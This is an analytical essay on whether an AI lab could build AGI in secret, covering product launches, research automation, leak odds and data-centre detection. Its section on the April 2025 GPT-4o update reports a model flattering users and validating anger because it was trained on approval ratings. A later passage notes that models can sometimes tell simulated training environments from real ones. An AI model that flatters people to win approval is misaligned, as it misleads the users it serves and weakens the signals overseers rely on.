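When OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022, it had already trained GPT-4, a much better model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, Brockman explained why the company released the weaker model first. He was sure that GPT-4 would change the world, and he wanted the systems for serving a language model to the public to be "battle-tested" before GPT-4 came out the following March. He didn't expect many people to love the weaker model. OpenAI had to pay the early version's testers, about 200 people, to use it.

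Then systems broke, and login became a serious bottleneck, which Brockman found absurd for a company building what he called magic AI technology. Staff also rushed to speed up inference by adopting more efficient code that the research side already had.

Altman gave different reasons. He told Stratechery that releasing a chat interface and GPT-4 together would have felt like a machine passing the Turing test, in which a computer must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He wanted to soften that shock by releasing them separately. The weaker model also attracted less demand, which he thought helped the company survive the first months. Both men may be right about their own motives, but they were recalling them after ChatGPT had succeeded.

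Only some of this experience helps a lab build AGI. Fast inference helps because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks, and every attempt means running the model. Building a login system that can handle millions of people doesn't help. In its notes on a 2025 conference, AI Engineer describes how Cursor built Cloud Agents, a product whose agents work on remote computers, alongside the system that trains Composer. Both need many computers on which a model can run code. But a closed lab can practise on its own training runs, and in Brockman's story the efficient code originally came from the researchers.

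Brockman called the billion users that followed "an investment" that would prove worthwhile as people moved from asking questions to having AI do things for them. But he conceded that chat is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models". A person who uses ChatGPT as a search engine may not notice that the new model can do a week of engineering, and so won't ask it to. That makes chat a poor guide to what a stronger model can do. Brockman also saw some truth in the criticism that OpenAI was late to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks.

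### The update that flattered everyone

Users' approval can badly mislead a lab, as OpenAI learned in April 2025. On April 24 and 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

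OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer to be told they are right. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

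In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's teams reviewed the components of the ChatGPT update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two reporters and their colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Before OpenAI released the new version, known internally as HH, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried it and warned that it felt off. But in A/B tests, people preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI had no test for flattery to settle the matter, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so OpenAI relied on the A/B results and released HH.

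Users then complained loudly and at once, and by Sunday the 27th OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. The complaints alerted the company to a problem it had missed in users' ratings, which had been a bad training signal. The version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, by Altman's own account, but it had brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose.

OpenAI promised that bad behaviour could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for flattery, planned trials with volunteers and committed to taking its hands-on testers more seriously. OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

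GPT-5, released that August, was less inclined to validate whatever people told it, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please people. A stronger model trained for approval would presumably be better at winning it and harder to catch doing so.

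### Learning each job after release

With all these methods, the model's weights change only when the lab trains it again, whereas a person who corrects a mistake at work usually does better the next day. Sutskever wants a system that can learn on the job like this, which researchers call continual learning. He had this in mind when he described the eager fifteen-year-old to Patel. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without a teacher scoring every turn, because they already have a sense of how well they are doing. Today's models, he said, "generalize dramatically worse than people".

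Patel extended the idea of learning on the job to many copies of one model. The copies could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they had learned, which people can't do. He suggested that the result might amount to superintelligence even if the model never improved its own software. Sutskever would say only that very rapid economic growth was possible. If Patel is right, the lab with the most copies at work would learn fastest, and a closed lab would keep falling further behind. This depends on customers letting the lab pool what its system learns while working for them, which a hospital or a bank might refuse.

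Whether this makes release part of building AGI depends on the definition. If AGI must already be able to do nearly all cognitive work, the fifteen-year-old isn't AGI until it has spent time in many workplaces. If it only has to be able to learn any job, the standard Sutskever prefers, a lab can finish it in private. It could even learn some jobs in SSI's offices, such as programming and AI research, but it could not learn to be a doctor there.

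Sutskever would not explain how to build a model that learns on the job, but it may not need a new method. Brockman told Stratechery that letting a model write notes to itself on a scratchpad and read them later "goes unreasonably far". He thinks it's a detail whether a model stores its memories in its weights or in a file. If he's right, existing products can already learn on the job in a crude way. But notes about one customer's work don't improve the model for anyone else unless the lab trains on them, so most of the benefit stays with that customer.

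### Doing without users

A closed lab can replace much of this feedback by hiring people to judge its model's answers, as Meta did with a product already on the market. Before the public launch, Nie and colleagues went through seven versions, relying mainly on internal testing and a few small public trials. Between the third and the seventh, the share of comparisons in which human judges preferred their model to OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4 to 46.2 per cent. In the flattery episode, OpenAI's in-house testers were right when the users' ratings were wrong. But paid testers can't easily tell a company whether anyone will want the product, as the 200 who tried ChatGPT showed. A lab that plans to sell nothing until it has superintelligence can accept that limitation.

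Simulated work is the second substitute. Even Cursor, which has plenty of live data, trains Composer mainly in artificial coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues write that this has worked very well. Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that these environments have to resemble a real user's computer as closely as possible, partly because a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake one. A closed lab can copy a programmer's computer without any customers, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer, who changes her mind and leaves things out of her instructions but knows what she meant.

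A lab needs neither users nor judges for problems whose answers a computer can check. The computer can run a program to see whether it passes the tests, or compare a calculation with the known result, so a model can make as many attempts as the lab's chips allow. Nie and colleagues note that models for practical work can learn from these verifiable rewards, while a model meant to be good company has no such standard. They cite steady progress in mathematics and programming, where models have reached gold-medal level in international olympiads.

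Cursor's later model, Composer 2.5, did well on coding tests, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that result came from live users. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a set of these tests when those models ran at lower reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, against $4.14 for Opus at its maximum setting. Cursor started from an open-source base model trained by someone else, then added its own training, much of it simulated.

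Products also take up a lab's attention. Altman told Stratechery that he had wanted to run an AGI research lab and had not expected to run "a big consumer Internet company". Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 he declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and postponed other projects. The postponed project it named was advertising, so this is better evidence that one product can crowd out another than that products harm research. The cancellation of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is stronger evidence, because a lab without products would not have had a product like it to cancel. Brockman said OpenAI cancelled Sora, however amazing the technology, because the company was so short of computing power and had to focus.

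User data probably does much less than money to raise a lab's chance of building AGI first. The experiments at Cursor and Meta measured how many edits users kept, how often they gave hearts and how much time they spent, but none was designed to test whether users had made a model better at reasoning. Nie and colleagues aimed only to keep their model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths from falling. A lab that keeps its models secret loses very little by lacking user data on tasks where a computer can check the work.

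A secret lab gives up more on tasks where the only test is whether a particular person got what they wanted, and this may become more important as models take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return to an agent only every few hours and to judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit, which they think will make feedback rarer but clearer. A secret lab can hire experts to judge a week's work, but each judgment will be expensive, and the expert won't be the person who needed the work done.

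## AI that speeds up the lab's own research

Research automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, could make secrecy much more practical by letting a lab benefit from its models without having customers. If a model can write code, run experiments and help design its successor, a team of 50 can do the work of a much larger one.

These AI researchers compete with customers for chips. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

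Even a lab in this position may get more computing power for research by serving customers. By a rough estimate from Anthropic's accounts, turning away all customers and free users in the first half of 2026 would have increased its research computing by about half. But after costs, the customers brought in about $3.60 for every dollar of computing spent on them and on free users. As long as Anthropic can use that money to get more chips, its AI researchers end up with more computing power than they would have without customers.

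The balance changes if the chips would arrive too late. Money earned this quarter may buy chips that don't arrive until next year, but a lab that expects its models to improve enormously within months would want them now.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, revenue creates its own feedback loop. Better models bring in money, which pays for the chips and data that improve the next models. The strengths of the different loops add up, so a lab with customers could reach runaway progress with less help from AI in its research than a closed lab would need, though they expect the economic loops to work more slowly. A closed lab can have a version of this loop if investors respond to private results, as Nvidia apparently did with SSI.

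### When each doubling comes faster

Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research and the lab's stock of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the systems do more research on the same chips, which speeds up progress. But the systems find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last.

The returns parameter, r, indicates which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the lab's total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is the capability a lab gets from a given amount of computing power.

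To double its efficiency, the lab has to multiply its cumulative research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the previous doubling also let the same chips do twice as much research per month. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next few go like this:

| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
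|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 20 |

Progress continues but slows down when r is below 1, and it accelerates when r is above 1. If r stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months. No real technology can do that, so r would have to fall eventually, but a lab could make a lot of progress first.

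Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the "return to research", which equals this ratio when progress is steady, is about 1. They take software efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, and divide the first growth rate by the second. The figure for software efficiency comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues.

Other estimates they list would change the answer a lot. In 2026, Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, estimated that efficiency was growing tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, r is about 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was growing only 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.83.

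Cunningham and colleagues also cite historical studies by Eth and Davidson, for the research group Forethought, and by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. These suggest that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself when people do the research. Whether it would accelerate if AI did the research is a separate question, and the evidence is too limited to say confidently whether we are above or below 1.

### Experiments need chips too

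The table assumes that a lab with twice as much AI labour gets twice as much research done. An AI researcher can have an idea in seconds, but the training run that tests it may take days. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

If half of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast AI researchers can only double its pace. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. At Anthropic, for example, Claude produced so much code that the people reviewing it became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

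Better software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them. That helps much less if researchers can trust only experiments close to the size of the full models, because those experiments grow as the models do. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labs can replace experimental computing with labour, but their results were inconclusive.

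AI agents may also run out of easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. Their employer METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier AI, tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster, in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. METR's very uncertain estimate is that the human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work for each further one per cent improvement.

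That was a hard test, because people had already found most of the easy improvements. A lab with a new, unrefined method might have many more left to find. SSI would be in this position if its research is as different as Sutskever says.

### What the labs have measured

Anthropic has built an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did none of the measured work at AL5. About 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

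The rise is striking, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks and still leave people with the ones that delay everything else. Anthropic also compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

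An agent-workday measures running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays may be worth less than one good day of a person's work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI also warned that its overall progress would probably not keep up with these figures, and that computing power might limit that progress more as other bottlenecks disappeared.

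OpenAI's spending per researcher began rising in late July, and within weeks it went from roughly $150 a day to $600. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he's right, OpenAI's researchers could use the model for more than a month before customers could. Some of the increase could reflect a more expensive model rather than more use.

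Both companies measured themselves, and both benefit from seeming to be ahead. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that standard tests of AI ability may not reflect real automation either. They propose tracking measures such as how a lab divides its research spending between capital and labour. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) replied that the results gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

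The best outside evidence came in November, after Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results had sped up 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the range at 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though this estimate was also very uncertain. It thought that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

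In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's result is newer and a little higher, but its range includes speedups well below a doubling, so the two findings may not conflict. METR also noted that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. If the company as a whole is only about twice as fast, either most of that speedup is lost to waiting for experiments or spent on less important work, or the employees overestimated it.

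Before publishing the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, explained that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". So a company with millions of users can sell the products of its research while keeping its methods secret.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

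A lab's research can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without adding staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

On past evidence, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, progress sustains itself only when those 4.5 points also double the lab's effective research effort, so each point must raise that effort by about 15 per cent.

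The actual gain seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no proven benefit for engineers. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's own survey of technical workers, would be about 4 per cent a point.

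This is reassuring only if r is close to 1. With Ho's tenfold growth in efficiency and an r of 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent figure would exceed it. The gain per point is also rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

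A lab might not notice when it crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. In this model, small improvements build on one another once the number passes 1, but this can happen before anyone sees faster progress. A lab can also progress rapidly for other reasons while the number is below 1.

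AI might also speed up some parts of a lab's research much more than others. AI systems that do research perform best on problems whose results a computer can check, such as making a training run cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues think a lab could get much faster at solving these problems while progress on abilities that are harder to check stayed slow. A closed lab might therefore automate most of its research and still be some distance from AGI.

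### Keeping an intelligence explosion quiet

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, considers what happens if AI greatly speeds up a company's research and the company tells nobody. It defines an intelligence explosion as a period of extremely fast growth in which AI surpasses people in every interesting domain, and calls a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

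A company might want secrecy for several reasons. Its best models would be more valuable as researchers than as products, so it would care less about having millions of users. News of its progress might make rivals work harder, or frighten a government into shutting the company down or taking it over. A foreign state that stole the model could close the gap quickly.

Secrecy might also become easier. Today hundreds of people have to know about a major project, and any of them may talk. The essayist imagines a few scientists directing thousands of AI workers that can't leave the building. The company could record everything these AIs do and erase their memories. It might also move other staff to unrelated teams, so that few people understood what was going on.

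The essayist guesses that an intelligence explosion would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, though the range of possible costs is far wider, and admits that a company building in public could raise such sums more easily. But a secretive company could keep selling weaker models while reserving the best for itself, or give a few very profitable firms, such as quantitative traders, limited access to better ones.

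One commenter objected that the scenario seems to require a sudden jump. If progress is gradual, then rivals stay close and cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, so a small lead is worth less. The commenter expected the largest companies to make any sudden gains that did occur.

The essayist answered that progress could be smooth inside a company but look sudden from outside. If a lab releases a model every six months and its software starts to double every two months instead of every six, the public sees three doublings in each release instead of one. The commenter replied that a slow and predictable acceleration wouldn't feel sudden, and that better models are not always much more useful.

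The essayist is right that progress that seemed gradual inside a lab could look sudden to outsiders. But the objection about competition is stronger, because several labs are automating their research at once. METR's figures suggest that the leading lab is speeding up considerably, but not yet enough to work in secret for six months and emerge with an unbeatable lead. A secret intelligence explosion looks plausible to me only if r turns out to be well above 1 and one lab gets there clearly before the rest.

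The scenario also starts with a company that already has tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Such a company, unlike SSI, has usually released products first and would be turning to secrecy late.

A fast, secret acceleration would probably lower q, the chance that things go well if the lab wins, because people would have less time to build safeguards. Automated safety research could offset some of this. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12 per cent. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that these figures are conservative, because the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work.

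### Starting behind with few chips

Research automation helps most when a lab has plenty of chips to run it on. If two labs have equally good software and full automation, but one has three times as many chips, then in the simple model the smaller lab takes three times as long to reach each level, whatever r is. If r is 1.5 and the smaller lab's first doubling takes six months, the larger lab's takes two months. In the model, the larger lab would finish its whole run of doublings in under ten months, before the smaller lab had completed its second.

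Real research doesn't divide so neatly among more workers, so the actual gap would probably be smaller. But the ratio of Anthropic's research computing to what SSI could afford, on generous assumptions, was three to one in early 2026 and was projected to be twelve to one the following year. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in capability.

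Software improvements may also be worth less to a small lab. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale, which compounds over three years to factors of about 16 and 3.4. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a possible reason that is more favorable to small labs. Researchers expected to have ever more chips, so they may have found methods that work best at large scale. A lab that had to manage with fewer chips would have a reason to look for different methods.

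A small lab can pay to use its rivals' AI agents for research. If 50 people used agents as much as OpenAI's median researcher does, the cost would be about $7.5 million a year. If they used them as much as OpenAI's heaviest users, it would be about $88 million. SSI could easily afford either. However, it would get the models later than their makers do, and it would have to send its unpublished work through a competitor's servers. That would be awkward for SSI, which is secretive enough to lock up job candidates' phones. Renting agents also wouldn't relieve the shortage of chips for experiments.

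So for a lab like SSI, automating research is a poor substitute for a better idea. If its method needs far less data or computing power than everyone else's, its automated researchers could do a lot with a modest number of chips. But its rivals' automated researchers might find the same method. Cunningham and colleagues think an advanced research system could discover, among other things, algorithms that learn from very little data and update a model's weights while people are using it. Experts told Globes they suspected SSI of building something close to this.

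## What a lab can hide, and from whom

If SSI has found an algorithm like that, its advantage will last only until a rival hears of the idea or works it out. A lab can try to keep five things secret: that the project exists, how big it is, what its systems can do, how they work, and the trained weights. These secrets leak in different ways. For example, a satellite image can show a competitor that a lab has an enormous new data centre without revealing anything about the lab's discoveries.

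### Whether anyone is trying

SSI has never hidden its existence, and it would have been hard to hide. SSI and NVIDIA name Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital among SSI's investors, and any investor who turned the company down also knows about it. A company that sells shares privately in the United States usually has to file a short public notice. Colleagues also notice when a famous researcher quits and won't say where he is going.

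A large company can hide a project more easily than a small one because it already has the staff, chips and money. In 2017 Google began work on Dragonfly, a search engine that would have complied with Chinese censorship. Only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees knew about it, but someone leaked documents to The Intercept, which broke the story in August 2018, little more than a year after the project began.

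A secret AGI project might stay hidden longer than Dragonfly did. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that automated research would let such a project involve fewer people. Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know what the newest systems could do.

The number of people matters a great deal. One objection listed in *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* is that the risk of a leak grows with the number who know the secret and with its importance. Suppose that each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n people over t years is then

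1 − 0.995^(n·t)

If each employee has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking something in a given year, and each decides independently, a lab of 50 people has a 22 per cent chance of at least one leak in one year and a 71 per cent chance over five. For 1,000 people, the chance is 99 per cent in the first year. The 0.5 per cent is invented, and real people don't decide independently, since one alarming discovery could make several of them talk at once. But on these numbers, even a lab as small as SSI would probably leak something during Altman's five years in the building.

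### Data centres are hard to miss

OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. These were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which come in racks of 72. A rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 per cent for the other computing equipment, which gives

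100,000 × 1.8 kW × 1.14 ≈ 205 megawatts (MW)

Cooling and electrical losses can add another 40 per cent at peak, for a total of nearly 290 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Nvidia's older H100 chips need less power, about 130 MW for 100,000 of them, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

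Epoch finds and measures such sites using mostly public evidence. Its analysts start with news, company announcements and existing lists, and sometimes search satellite images of a whole county. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for newly cleared land there and compared the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

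Unlike a warehouse or a factory, an AI data centre has large cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use this to work out how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. Backup generators burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air pollution permit. The application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

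The method can produce large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch therefore compares several sources where it can. For Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

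Outsiders could watch OpenAI's main site grow. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) put the computers' power at 421 MW and noted that four more buildings had roofs but were not yet confirmed as operational. By November, Epoch AI estimated 824 MW, a cost of $31.2 billion and as much computing power as 1.02 million H100s. Rivals get plenty of warning, because the largest sites take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Competitors and investors can also buy this kind of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies its own model, based partly on satellite images.

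It is harder to learn who is using the computers. AI companies often rent them, and Epoch says the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. But suppliers like to advertise. The Next Web (2026) reports that after Astra's release, the head of Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied with the type and number of chips, and added that 400,000 were coming online next.

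### Projects too small to see

Outsiders can find a data centre this way only if it is big enough. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a site must be to blend in with ordinary buildings, with a view to enforcing treaties that would limit AI. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside |
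|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. This threshold depends on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

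Electricity records have a similar limit, because small data centres are hard to distinguish from other businesses by their power use. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, but millions of other businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten give sizes but don't estimate the probability of detection. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much a determined state could hide, and a commenter quoted the estimate on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. It assumes that the United States and China agree to limit AI, that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the American enforcement and the Chinese effort are competent. Under those assumptions, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's relevant computing power (an 80 per cent confidence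 interval) without the Americans getting unambiguous evidence.

The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Abilene holds now, but the scenario is set in a future with far more chips and leaves out the chance that someone discovers the project later. The group's members disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Applied to the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count today, the same percentages give about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. A private company could presumably hide less, because it has none of a state's powers.

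Governments have lost track of chips on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power.

A small team testing a new method needs far less than this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. In an extreme example, Sutskever estimates that the transformer's inventors used the equivalent of about two of today's chips for an experiment, which together draw about as much power as an electric kettle.

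SSI's early work could therefore have been almost invisible, but its next stage won't be. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the roughly $5 billion that Nvidia reportedly invested would build a data centre of about 130 MW, 13 times the size at which satellite detection starts to work well. If SSI rents its computers instead, outsiders will still see the building but may not find out who is using it.

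### What the systems can do

Before a release, a lab's staff know what its newest system can do, as do any testers, investors or officials the lab chooses to tell. The AI Futures Project guesses in its essay that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it. GPT-4 fits this range, since OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and announced it seven months later.

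The essay predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep its abilities secret for longer but would tell the White House. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew might see the whistleblower as a traitor. This is speculation about motives, but a president could know about a project while Congress and the public did not.

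Hiding a system's abilities can also give foreign spies a reason to break in. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that cybersecurity specialists were very interested in Anthropic's Mythos model, but that China could not try it and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He said AI companies are even more attractive targets because they hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities. A public release would remove the motive to steal a model to learn its abilities, but not the motive to steal the vulnerabilities.

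Some systems would be very hard to keep secret. The AI Futures Project essay concedes that a lab couldn't train AGI in secret if it had to learn from millions of customer interactions. If the system Sutskever compares to a fifteen-year-old has to learn each job in real workplaces, the companies using it will see how good it is getting.

### Methods and the people who know them

A research method leaves little physical trace, but people can explain it to one another. In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that going to a party in San Francisco was enough to learn the labs' technical secrets, without any espionage operation. He was arguing for much stricter security, so he had a reason to exaggerate. He also expected these secrets to matter more within a few years than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger.

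Labs can also lose methods to ordinary hacking. Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023, but the public found out only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

After more than two years, the public has little more than hints and speculation about SSI's research. Its rivals may know more. Daniel Gross, who ran SSI before he left for Meta, can't lawfully hand over trade secrets, but he presumably remembers what the company was trying to do.

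Nvidia, which supplies most of SSI's competitors, saw SSI's research before it invested. It has presumably promised to keep the research confidential, but the two companies also plan to work together on Nvidia's computing platforms, using SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI". If Nvidia changes its chips to suit SSI's method, other customers could learn something about that method by studying the chips.

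### The weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished system without having to understand the method behind it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The lab still has its own copy, so it may never notice the theft.

Weights can leak without espionage. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A lab that shares weights with many outsiders should treat them as public.

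A closed lab can keep its weights in fewer places than a company that serves the public, which helps against ordinary thieves. States are a much bigger threat. According to AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a standard operation by a state-backed group costs up to $10 million and involves about 100 people, and more than 100 of these take place worldwide each year. The most capable states can spend up to $1 billion on a top-priority target over several years and use about 1,000 people, about twenty times SSI's staff.

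### The Manhattan Project

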